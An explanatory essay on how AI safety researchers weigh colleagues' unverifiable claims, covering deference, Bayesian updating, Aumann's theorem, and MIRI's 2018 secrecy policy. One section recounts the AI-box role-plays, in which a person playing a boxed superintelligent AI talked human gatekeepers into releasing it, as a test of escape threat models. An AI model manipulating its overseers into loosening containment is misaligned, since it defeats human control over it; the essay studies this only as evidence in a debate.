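# How AI safety researchers judge claims their colleagues cannot prove

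## Why do AI safety researchers make so many claims that others cannot check?

AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, up to and including human extinction. The field is small, and much of what its members tell one another is unverifiable, meaning that the hearer cannot check it now. The evidence may be secret or private, it may be something the speaker cannot put into words, or it may not exist yet. Members still have to choose projects, jobs and grants partly based on such claims.

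In a typical case, a researcher at an AI organisation tells a colleague elsewhere that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can) will probably arrive within twenty years. When the colleague asks why, the researcher answers that many of the reasons must stay secret, because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. This leaves the colleague with no argument to examine. A researcher with a dangerous insight would give this answer, but so would one who wanted funding and had found a claim that nobody could refute, or an honest one who had mistaken a weak idea for a dangerous one.

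### Five kinds of unverifiable claim

Researchers withhold some evidence because they consider it an information hazard, meaning that spreading it could cause harm even though it is true. In AI safety, they usually worry that an insight into how powerful systems work will help people build them before anyone can make them safe. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit from which much of the field grew, adopted a policy of keeping most new results to itself. Others cannot judge whether such a hazard is real without seeing the information.

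**Withheld by contract or employer.** A researcher at OpenAI or Google DeepMind may know how an unreleased model behaves and have no permission to say. Around 2022, as they turned research into products, such companies began to restrict what staff could publish, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025), an article in a publication that covers AI. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If that is right, outsiders have a worse problem than missing evidence, because the evidence that does get out is a skewed sample. (The account is also an unverifiable claim in its own right, since readers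 cannot question an unnamed source.)

Some claims are hard to check because researchers share them only in private conversation. Someone might hear over dinner that people at a certain company are alarmed by their latest results. Nobody has forbidden publication, but talking is quicker than writing, so nobody writes the remark down. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that a person who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write. By the time two more people have repeated the remark, they have often dropped its source and its caveats.

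**Some claims rest on skill the speaker cannot put into words.** For example, an experienced researcher might read a proposal and say that it will not work, but be unable to give a reason beyond a sense that such projects go wrong. Researchers call this skill "taste". The speaker would gladly give the reasons if they came to mind.

Some of these claims are about a future no one can yet observe. They include forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, which the field calls timelines, and predictions about how a system far more capable than any existing one would treat its makers. Even if a researcher publishes every step of the reasoning, colleagues cannot yet check whether the prediction is correct.

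Claims are often hard to check for several of these reasons at once. Even if the secret AGI forecast were fully disclosed, the colleague would still have to wait up to twenty years to see whether it was right.

### Where the claims circulate

Some AI safety researchers work on safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models. Others work at non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates new models. University departments long treated alignment, the study of how to make AI act according to human values, as a fringe interest, but that has changed quickly. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and the publication Transformer put the programme's admission rate close to Harvard's.

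The non-profits get their money from a few donors, most of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct philanthropy to wherever it does the most good. Transformer reported in 2025 that the best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

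People often move between these organisations. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded the Center, had worked at OpenAI and later led safety at a US government centre for AI standards. METR's own founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving. Many people in the field who live in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends or partners at an organisation whose claims they need to assess.

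Much of the written argument appears on three websites. LessWrong is a forum for people interested in better reasoning, and many alignment researchers publish there first. The Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, admits authors only once existing members trust them, and its moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient. The Effective Altruism Forum carries wider debates, including several about when to trust other people's opinions. Journals and conferences matter less. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and he compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Researchers therefore often see a claim before any referee has reviewed it, and they frequently know the person making it. This is efficient, but critics blame it for groupthink.

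### Trust in ordinary science

Researchers outside AI safety also rely on people in place of evidence. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person who has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for a claim also has good reasons to believe the claim, even without being able to follow the evidence. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, part of a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. About 50 physicists spent roughly 50 person-years collecting the data to isolate and measure 47 events involving charmed particles. Many of the authors could not have explained how a given number in the paper was obtained, and none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require, because they were all experimentalists.

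Hardwig added the condition that a chain of people who trust one another must end with someone who has the evidence. The hearer's reasons are about the speaker, not the subject, so learning that an expert has evidence for a proposition does not strengthen the case for it.

Hardwig also listed reasons a layman may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert. The expert may have a stake in the matter, may be lying or unwilling to admit a mistake, or may be covering for peers or giving way to their pressure. Hardwig thought these suspicions matter less among fellow experts, because peers can test the argument itself and will catch a biased colleague. When the argument is secret, they can't test it, so even a researcher with fifteen years in alignment who hears the secret AGI forecast is in the same position as Hardwig's layman. The speaker's motives would be beside the point in an ordinary seminar,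 but here they are among the few things worth asking about.

Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991. According to Rolin's summary of that paper in *Trust in Science* (2020), a trustworthy witness must be honest, competent in the domain, conscientious, and able to judge the limits of his or her own knowledge. Hardwig argued that good institutions cannot take the place of good character, because no institution is "people-proof". The rival view is that they can, because scientists who cheat will lose their careers. Rolin also reports the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold's argument that this view assumes misconduct is always discovered and effectively punished. Neither assumption is safe in ordinary science, and the first has almost no support when the evidence for a claim is kept private.

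Not everyone accepts that science needs trust. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trusting a speaker, which means acting on the assumption that the speaker has good reasons, from relying on one, which means assuming only that the speaker is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A lost hiker given uncertain directions will follow them, but will ask again on meeting someone else. An AI safety researcher could similarly plan for the possibility that the secret forecast is right without believing it. This is sensible, but it solves less here than in Machery's examples. Asking again helps only if the next person knows the way independently, and Machery holds that reliance is justified only where the hearer has genuine indicators of the speaker's competence and intentions.

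### Deference, and the two opinions a person can hold

Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because that person holds it, not because of the arguments. Following a manager's plan is different because it requires no change of belief. Deference also differs from averaging the opinions of everyone nearby. *Epistemic deference*, a short note from within the community, points out that a person who defers can pick a single authority and ignore the rest.

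AI safety researchers try to separate their own reading of the arguments from the view they hold after considering what others think. Suppose a researcher, going by the arguments alone, puts the chance of AGI within twenty years at 30 per cent. This is her independent impression, which many in the field call her inside view. She then learns that several people she respects say 70 per cent, and she moves to 50. This is her all-things-considered view, which is normally the better guide to action. In discussion, though, she should give the 30, or give both figures and label them. A listener who mistakes the 50 for her independent impression will double-count the opinions of the people she deferred to.

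### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should decide which of two disagreeing experts to defer to. He named five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice in this sense has no opinions in the field that he is confident enough to use. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later criticism, says that one can assess the issue for oneself or assess the reliability of the people testifying, and that Goldman chose the second because experts have the advantage of training. AI safety researchers are not novices in general, and on many questions they can check a colleague's claims against what they know themselves. But a claim they cannot verify makes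 them novices on that question, and no amount of training helps if the evidence is secret.

Applied to the five kinds of unverifiable claim, Goldman's sources fare roughly as follows.

| Why hearers cannot check | Arguments | Agreement | Credentials | Interests | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | Fail | Fails outside the circle that knows the secret | Weak | Usable | Fails while the secret lasts |
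| Contract or employer | Fail until release | Weak: insiders share an employer | Usable | Usable | Usable once products appear |
| Private conversation | Survive only second-hand | Fails if all heard one source | Fail if the source is unnamed | Fail if the source is unnamed | Fails if the source is unnamed |
| Inarticulate skill | Fail | Usable if each judges separately | Weak | Usable | Usable where results come soon |
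| Unobserved future | Usable, not decisive | Weak: opinions spread | Weak | Weak: bias may be field-wide | Fails for the distant claim itself |

When experts give arguments, a hearer may be able to assess the premises and see that they support the conclusion. If not, the hearer can still watch how the experts argue. Goldman thought that if one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, this is a fair though inconclusive sign that the first has greater expertise. Hearers can use both methods in public debates about timelines, but neither when a researcher states a claim without an argument.

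Agreement is the source most likely to mislead, and Goldman used probability theory to show why. Let H be the disputed claim. Learning that expert X believes H should multiply the hearer's odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false).

Learning that Y also believes H multiplies the odds again, by how many times likelier Y is to believe H if it is true than if it is false, given that X already believes it. If Y would follow X just as readily in either case, this ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Suppose the hearer starts at even odds, and X is twice as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. X's word raises the odds to 2 to 1. They stay at 2 to 1 if nine more people merely follow X, but would rise to 1,024 to 1 if those nine were as reliable as X and had reached the view separately. Goldman's examples of people whose numbers add no evidence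 were a guru's followers and the spreaders of a rumour. An outsider who endorses a secret result on the word of those who have seen it also adds no evidence, however able the outsider is.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, since they record that earlier experts found someone competent. They make it more likely that a researcher could have had a dangerous insight, but they have little bearing on whether a particular researcher did.

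A hearer can discover an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cited a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. He worried more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating its evidence to outsiders to win funds, because then there is no unbiased expert to prefer. This worry applies to AI timelines, because a belief that AGI is near makes the companies' work look more valuable and the safety groups' work look more urgent. A hearer who discounts everyone with something to gain may therefore have few people left to consult.

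Goldman thought track records were perhaps the novice's best evidence. He gave the example of a prediction that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer can assess it today, but anyone will be able to check it on the day, and a person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. A company researcher's hints about an unreleased model can be checked in the same way, often within months. A forecast for the 2040s cannot be checked that soon, so hearers have to rely on the same person's shorter-term forecasts and hope that the skill carries over. A result that stays secret may never be checked, and its author could be wrong about ten in a row without anyone outside noticing. To judge the secret AGI forecast, the colleague is left with the speaker's credentials and interests, and whatever the colleague knows of the speaker's honesty and capacity for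 self-criticism. Hardwig's list includes these last two, which have no separate entry on Goldman's.

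## How far should a colleague's bare word change your mind?

A colleague who asserts a claim without giving a reason still provides some evidence. Under Bayes' rule, which Goldman used, the hearer multiplies the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the colleague is to assert the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a colleague at an AI company says that an unpublished training method will produce a large jump in capability. The hearer had given this a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. The colleague would say it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 15 per cent of the time if it were false. That is six times as often, so the odds rise to 6 to 9, which is a 40 per cent chance. In other words, out of 1,000 claims like this one, the colleague would assert 90 of the 100 true ones and 135 of the 900 false ones, so 90 of the 225 assertions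 would be true. The hearer should still think the claim more likely false than true, even though the colleague is good, because false claims of this kind outnumber true ones nine to one. If the hearer had started at 1 per cent, the same colleague's word would have raised the chance only to about 6 per cent.

A second, equally reliable colleague who reached the view separately multiplies the odds by 6 again, to 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. If the second colleague only repeats the first, the belief stays at 40 per cent. Real cases usually fall in between. If the second colleague repeats the first colleague's view half the time and judges independently the other half, the belief rises to about 52 per cent, much closer to 40 than to 80. Two people's views can also be linked even if they have never spoken, for instance if both relied on the same faulty test.

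### What raises the 15 per cent

The hearer has to estimate all of these figures. The 90 per cent matters less than one might expect, because it cannot go above 100. Good and poor witnesses differ mostly in how often they assert things that are false, and this rate can rise for several reasons.

An incompetent colleague mistakes more false claims for true ones. If that rate doubles from 15 to 30 per cent, the ratio falls to 3 and the hearer should be only 25 per cent confident in the claim. A dishonest colleague makes mistakes at the original 15 per cent rate but also lies. If this colleague asserts one in five of the claims he or she doesn't believe, he or she will assert 32 per cent of false claims, 15 per cent by mistake and 17 per cent (a fifth of the remaining 85) as lies.

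Reporting only successes does about as much damage, even if nobody lies. Suppose a colleague runs three independent checks of the claim, each as reliable as the single check in the original example, and mentions only those that support it. If the claim is false, the chance that at least one check will wrongly support it is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39 per cent.

| Colleague | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
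|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 90% | 15% | 6 | 40% |
| Less competent | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Lies one time in five | 92% | 32% | 2.9 | 24% |
| Reports the best of three checks | 99.9% | 39% | 2.6 | 22% |
| Would say it regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |

Selection can also happen between people. If twenty researchers investigate a question separately, and the hearer learns only that at least one of them was alarmed, the ratio is about 1.04 and the hearer's belief hardly moves from 10 per cent. Rumours often reach people in this form, because researchers who are not alarmed have nothing to report.

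A colleague's reticence doesn't weaken their word as evidence if it is unrelated to the answer. A colleague who speaks up only one time in ten, whatever the evidence suggests, will assert the claim 9 per cent of the time if it is true and 1.5 per cent if it is false, so the assertion is still 6 times as likely if the claim is true. But if an employer releases good news and withholds bad news, a hearer who doesn't know this will overestimate this ratio for the good news and learn too little from silence.

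### Aumann's theorem

Researchers often give a probability for a claim instead of asserting it, and a colleague who had a different probability must decide whether to change it. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot openly disagree about a probability if they have common priors and common knowledge of rationality. Having common priors means that both know they would have given the same probabilities before learning anything. Common knowledge of rationality means that each updates by Bayes' rule, each knows that the other does, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Under these assumptions, if their current probabilities are also common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

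Two people could reach agreement without showing each other any evidence. Suppose both initially think a claim is 10 per cent likely, and each knows the other does too. One has secret evidence that multiplies the odds by 6, and announces 40 per cent. The other has separate secret evidence that halves the odds, and announces about 5 per cent. Each can work out from the other's announcement how strong the other's evidence must be. Combining the two pieces of evidence multiplies the original odds by 3, so both arrive at 25 per cent.

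The calculation fails if the hearer and the colleague might have started from different probabilities. The colleague could have started at 10 per cent and found strong evidence, or started at 40 and found none. The hearer should change their estimate a lot in the first case and not at all in the second, but can almost never tell which case applies when the colleague gives only a probability.

In *Ingroup Deference* (2023), Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, applied the theorem to effective altruists. He counts two people as disagreeing only if both know whose probability is higher. In his example, Jack checks the weather forecast and Jill does not. She knows that he has probably changed his mind about rain, but she doesn't know which way to change her own estimate until she sees him reach for an umbrella. Similarly, if someone says only that a visit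 to a laboratory "changed my timelines", colleagues can't tell whether to lengthen or shorten their own.

Trammell, replying to a commenter, denied that secret evidence explains why members of the field go on disagreeing. If two people share a prior and trust each other's reasoning, learning that they disagree should move them both, even if each has evidence the other hasn't seen. A disagreement that persists after both know about it must therefore involve at least some doubt about priors or about rationality.

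Trammell's example is the disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some people side with Yudkowsky because Zuckerberg has engaged far less with the arguments. Trammell replied that Yudkowsky's belief in the risk after decades of thought is evidence for it, but that Zuckerberg remaining unconvinced by such an expert is evidence against it. He argued that both pieces of evidence are stronger the more expert Yudkowsky is. He compared this to Sikhism, where Sikh scholars presumably know the arguments best but should still learn something from most people finding the religion too implausible to look into.

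This is a useful check on insiders, but I would not rely on it heavily for claims that few outsiders have heard, because people can't have rejected a claim they haven't heard.

### When to move towards one's own circle

Trammell had long assumed that effective altruists should defer to one another no more than to anyone else, because a movement whose members defer more to each other becomes an echo chamber. He began to doubt this after the community seemed to have been ahead of most people on Covid and AI progress. His alternative starts by separating two possible sources of disagreement, different priors and different information. There is no agreed way to handle different priors, but different information is easier to deal with. Someone who has watched a community for years may know how much each source contributes.

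He showed this with a small model. Half of a population are sceptics, who start with a probability of 1/3 for some event, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. Everyone knows that a woman, A, has done research on the event. The research had a 1 in 10 chance of justifying an increase of 1/6 in her probability, a 1 in 10 chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and an 8 in 10 chance of showing nothing. She now gives the event a probability of 1/2.

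An outsider, B, cannot tell whether A is a sceptic who found something or an enthusiast who found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so B sees only a 1/9 chance that A found something. A finding would justify raising his probability by 1/6, so he raises it by 1/9 of that, or 1/54. If B is a sceptic, this takes him from 33 per cent to about 35 per cent. C knows A well and remembers that she used to be a sceptic. She must have found something, so C should raise his probability by the full 1/6, to 1/2 if he began as a sceptic and to 2/3 if he began as an enthusiast. If C had remembered her as an enthusiast, he should not have changed his probability at all.

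Trammell concluded from this that you should move towards a group's unusual belief if you have reason to think it came more from learning, and less from other causes, than outsiders would expect. Under the same rule, you should move towards everyone else's view if the group held the belief from the start or attracted people who already held it.

He tentatively applied this to three questions. He would give effective altruists' opinions on existential risk from AI slightly more weight than other people's. Many of them were worried before much research existed, and people who found the worry absurd tended to leave, but he thought learning had shaped their views somewhat more than outside sceptics would guess. He would give their opinions much more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because many believers, himself included, had started with ordinary views and changed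 them after a lot of research. He would give their opinions less weight than other people's on polyamory, because he thought the community had attracted people open to it and had not studied the question especially carefully.

The same rule works for individuals. If a colleague joined an AI company expecting AGI in fifty years and now expects it in five, the change is evidence that he or she has learned something. A colleague who has said "five years" since university, and took the job because of it, provides less. (People's memories of how they came to a belief are not very reliable, so old writing is better evidence than their own account.)

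Trammell also limited the rule by requiring anyone who claims this kind of edge to explain why outsiders have not acquired the same knowledge. Investors could make a lot of money from knowing that explosive growth was coming, so they have good reason to find out why believers expect it. If they looked and remained unconvinced, a lack of information cannot explain much of the disagreement. In reply to a commenter, he also accepted that a rule may have little practical use if it is hard enough to apply.

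### Do borrowed probabilities lead to bad decisions?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made two objections in the comments under *Ingroup Deference*. The first was that one should surely move towards the views of a group whose beliefs were unusual from the start and have often turned out right. Trammell answered that outsiders can see this track record too, so an insider needs some further reason to give the record more weight than outsiders do.

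Ngo's other objection was to deference itself. Defying a consensus makes a person more likely to be wrong, but it also tends to make success more valuable. In his example, a planner thinks a new plan has a 90 per cent chance of working and will earn $1,000 if it does. Experts think it has a 10 per cent chance and will earn $100. If the planner weights both views equally, the average probability is 50 per cent and the average earnings are $550, which multiply to give the plan a value of $275. But the plan is worth $900 on the planner's view and $10 on the experts', which averages to $455. Ngo concluded that all-things-considered probabilities should rarely guide action.

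Trammell replied that the chance of success and the value of success are often linked, and that this is no reason to give up ordinary probabilities. Someone who sees the corner of a buried object may think it is either a treasure chest or a boulder, and that a chest would be easier to dig out. The value of digging is the probability that the object is treasure, times the probability of getting it out if it is, times what the treasure is worth. Both probabilities can be all-things-considered probabilities.

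Ngo's own figures support this reply. An equal mixture of the two views gives a 50 per cent chance of success, but nine-tenths of that chance comes from the planner's view, on which success pays $1,000. The expected payment given success is therefore $910, and the overall expected payment is half that, $455. The $275 came from averaging the earnings as though they had nothing to do with the chance of success. Still, Ngo was describing a mistake that people can easily make, particularly if a colleague gives them only a blended probability and not the views behind it.

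Another commenter doubted that defying majority opinion is usually worthwhile. A pilot who tries a landing method that 99 per cent of pilots consider unreasonable gains little if it works and may lose the aircraft if it doesn't. Ngo argued that supporters of modesty had never given a principled account of when to act against the opinion of most of the world's eight billion people. He preferred to work out which action each view supports and then compromise between those actions.

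### Modesty and its critics

That exchange continued an argument from 2017. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should in most cases give "scarcely any attention" to the view they find most persuasive, and should instead follow an idealised consensus of experts. The case for modesty rests largely on symmetry. If several people, including me, are equally able to judge a question, my answer is not more accurate just because it is mine.

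Yudkowsky took the opposite side in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He argued that one should ask whether the people behind a consensus gain anything by being right. Traders who spot a mispriced share can make money by correcting it, so an amateur should not expect to beat the market. He contrasted this with the Bank of Japan, whose policy he believed was costing the country enormous sums. The bank's governors would not gain personally from a better policy, and no outsider could profit by correcting them, so he thought it reasonable to side with the economists who said the bank was wrong.

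Yudkowsky also argued, in Trammell's summary, that modesty must be mistaken because it would require people to take seriously the existence of God, or the possibility that they are as deluded as a patient in a psychiatric ward. He proposed that people instead keep track of how reliable different people are, including themselves. The first argument did not move Trammell, because he does give both possibilities some weight. He found the proposal sensible in practice but asked what to do when those who disagree feel that they have been keeping track too.

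The two positions differ less than they seem to when a colleague shows no argument for a claim. A hearer who distrusts modesty has no argument to assess and can only fall back on what they already believed. Yudkowsky's question about incentives also counts against many secret claims, because the people who make them seldom lose anything by being wrong. A modest hearer doesn't have to believe the colleague either, because modesty also means counting other experts, most of whom have not accepted the claim.

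Much of the dispute is therefore about which experts to count. Ngo raised this question in 2020, in reply to an essay that discussed deference only among effective altruists. The essay held that members generally have better opinions the longer they have been in the community. Ngo agreed, except on issues where the whole community is wrong, because there long membership would make a person's opinions worse and nobody inside would notice.

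In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded Redwood Research, takes a position between Lewis and Yudkowsky. He thinks it is fine for people to believe things on others' word, as long as they know they are doing so. He had been persuaded to take AI safety seriously by a short argument that superintelligence would matter enormously and that nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it. Ten years later he still accepted the conclusion, but he could see that he had mistaken a sketch of a proof for a complete one. The argument skipped several steps, such as showing that useful technical work was possible before anyone knew how AGI would be built.

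Shlegeris's remedy borrows from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A Lean user who has not yet proved a step can type "sorry", and the program will treat the step as proved and check the rest. Shlegeris recommends doing the same with beliefs. A person can write "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" beside a step in their reasoning and still believe the conclusion, but they will then know what sort of news should change their mind.

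*Dangers of deference*, a short essay from 2022, points out that people who adopt an opinion without the details behind it cannot update it correctly. Suppose the hearer who went from 10 to 40 per cent on a colleague's word about a training method later learns that a similar method has failed at other laboratories. Whether this should lower the estimate depends on whether the colleague already knew about the problem and had a way round it. A hearer who noted that the increase rested on the colleague's word can go back and ask whether the failure matters, but one who remembers only "40 per cent" will probably guess, or fail to notice that the news is relevant.

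Shlegeris worried that members of a community might be too embarrassed to admit that they don't follow an accepted argument, which would let holes in it go unnoticed and put off careful newcomers. He also worried that they might look down on anyone who trusts other people's judgement, including those whose jobs leave no time to work everything out. He wanted people to be able to question a single step of an argument without seeming to reject its conclusion, and to change their minds about that step without having to say immediately how it affects their other beliefs.

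## What happened when researchers asked to be trusted on work they kept secret?

In late 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research but kept asking for donations. Donors and colleagues then argued in public about how much to trust it. Yudkowsky, its founder, had asked for similar trust on a much smaller scale in 2002.

### The AI-box role-plays

Some people who worried about superintelligent AI thought its makers could keep it harmless by sealing it in a computer and talking to it only by text. Yudkowsky thought it would persuade someone to let it out. When people told him that nothing an AI said could persuade them, he offered to play the AI in a private conversation of at least two hours, with the other person as gatekeeper. He would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. As Yudkowsky records on his page about the tests, he played Nathan Russell in March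 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and persuaded both to let him out.

Neither side published the conversations. When a member of a mailing list asked to see them, Yudkowsky replied, "Still secret. That's part of the point." He thought people who read the transcripts would say that the argument would never have worked on them.

Outsiders therefore had only the participants' word, though here it was fairly good evidence. Another list member, Michael Wiik, asked what the test would prove if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper was the one who had to announce the escape. A gatekeeper who did so gave up the money and admitted he had been persuaded, so he had little reason to lie.

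The result was harder to interpret. Hal Finney (2002), also on the list, was impressed but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. He suggested that others question the gatekeeper publicly before each test, which would have let outsiders judge the gatekeeper's commitment without seeing the secret part. Yudkowsky himself called the tests "strictly anecdotal evidence".

After people began offering him thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes his account of this and objects that keeping an experiment's notes secret is contrary to scientific method. His admission of the losses makes his wins easier to believe. But outsiders can't tell whether he won with an argument that would work on most people or with something that happened to suit the people he beat.

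### What MIRI announced in 2018

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced a new policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). MIRI would keep most results to itself unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety.

Soares described the secret work only in outline. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a system in small steps until it performs better but often leaves them unsure how it works inside. MIRI was looking for an alternative that people could understand from the start. Soares wrote that nobody there expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it might eventually lead to a way to tackle all the basic problems of alignment. He also said he had solved the original version of tiling agents, a problem from MIRI's public agenda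 about how an AI could justify trusting a successor that reasons as it does. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

Soares's best-known reason for secrecy was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI could safely publish all its results if they were like interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number. This shows how large the error in a calculation could be, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. The results might instead be like probability theory. It can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop systems that can. Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which of the two its ideas would resemble, so he wanted to delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

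Soares also wanted to stop researchers from censoring their own thinking. He and several others had noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. When MIRI held retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private, people reported that they could think more freely and take their brainstorming further. Soares feared that the ideas they had been avoiding might include most of the important ones. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea first and work out later whether it was safe to make public. This is plausible, but the evidence was researchers' reports about their own minds, which readers also had to take on trust.

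The remaining reasons were about saving time. Soares compared MIRI's ideas to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but needed hundreds of pages to convey it. Other scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce Faraday's findings to a few equations. MIRI's researchers thought they would progress faster if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas to people who had little use for them.

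Since the policy covered dull results as well as dangerous ones, outsiders could learn very little from the secrecy itself. Colleagues have some reason to think a result is special if a researcher withholds it after publishing nine others, but when an institute withholds nearly everything, a secret result is about as likely to be worthless as any other. Soares said he was trying to convey what he believed, not to give an argument that should persuade any rational person. He also acknowledged that the case for MIRI's progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations, so even full publication might not have settled whether the work was any good.

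Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers and get useful criticism, and harder for donors to judge whether its work deserved support. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment but thought MIRI would probably have to accept most of the other drawbacks in full.

### Giving money without seeing results

MIRI opened its yearly fundraiser four days after the announcement and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well past its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). Many people were evidently still willing to give, but the total doesn't show how many gave because of the secret work and how many because of what MIRI had already published.

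A donor who writes as Larks published a long comparison of AI safety charities in 2019 and found it hard to recommend MIRI "in good faith" when it disclosed so little. Larks accepted that some safety research is too dangerous to publish, and that refusing to fund secret work would give honest researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous findings. But Larks also saw that funding anyone who says "trust me, it's important and has to be secret" would attract charlatans.

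Larks also listed other reasons an organisation might publish nothing. It might have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to be caught. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested they at least believed in their work, but Larks thought history had many examples of talented teams that worked in isolation for years on something pointless. Even if the secret work was good, hiding it would make the field look unproductive to people thinking of joining it.

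One MIRI supporter explained that they had never followed its technical research well or relied on outside experts to check it. They trusted MIRI because its public writing about why AI was dangerous and which problems mattered had seemed sensible for years. *Embedded Agency*, a series of explanatory articles published in 2018, had then made the purpose of the mathematics clear to them for the first time. They therefore expected MIRI's less visible work to be sensible too.

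The supporter also argued that secrecy had taken away less than people thought. Most academics had ignored MIRI's work when it was public. The few outsiders who engaged with it, such as Paul Christiano, had mostly said that they didn't see why it would succeed, and the supporter doubted that they could ever have proved that it would fail. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had paid people to evaluate the research. To the suspicion that MIRI had nothing to publish, the supporter replied that it had been cautious even with good results, and had spent almost six months deciding whether to release one of its best, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

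This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion of dishonesty, but a weaker one to the worry about talented people wasting their time. Someone can choose an important problem for good reasons and still have a poor method for solving it. The supporter had little evidence about the method, and the outside researchers best able to judge it were unconvinced.

Another donor had discussed the research with MIRI's staff. When the staff could not convey why they found an idea promising, the donor became less confident that it was natural and correct, since good ideas tend to be easier to explain. The donor still preferred to give money and state the concerns openly. Donors can't judge work this way if nobody tries to explain it to them, so a policy of secrecy hides some of the evidence against an idea along with the evidence for it.

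A researcher who disclosed that MIRI had funded their work offered a simpler rule. Donors could judge an organisation by its public output and treat its secret work like a charity's administrative costs. Donors would rather not pay for these, but the organisation might still be the best use of their money. The rule is hard to exploit because an organisation gets no credit for claiming to have secrets. Under it, an organisation that has stopped publishing has a weaker case for funding each year.

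Critics also complained that nobody could learn what MIRI had tried, an objection that doesn't depend on doubting MIRI's honesty. Soares had conceded that others might waste time rediscovering its results. Another group could also spend years on an approach without knowing that MIRI had abandoned it.

MIRI did send donors a yearly report, and in the one for 2019 it said progress had been slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, because organisations differ more in how optimistic and salesy they are than in how much they achieve. The supporter thought a bad report was more informative than a good one. That seems right, since an organisation that mainly wanted donations would be much less likely to admit slow progress. The supporter relied heavily on these reports. Without them, the supporter would have had to plan as though the secret part of MIRI did not exist, in case its staff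 announced after five years that they had long considered the work hopeless.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In July 2019, while donors were deciding whether to fund secret research, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, objected to secret reasons for a forecast. Her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" gave the example of an unnamed AI organisation that kept secret many of its reasons for expecting AGI within twenty years. (One commenter guessed that she meant MIRI.) A colleague of hers had called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought a lie was the most likely explanation.

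Taylor's main argument was that predicting that AGI will arrive soon attracts money. The founder of the Human Brain Project said in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people already considered it a failure in 2013. She also described Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which aimed to build intelligent machines. It alarmed Americans enough that American companies formed a research consortium to compete, but the Japanese project fell far short of its goals. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get government funding. Taylor saw a similarity to this in arguments that "we" must build AGI before less careful people do, and must discuss the strategy only in private.

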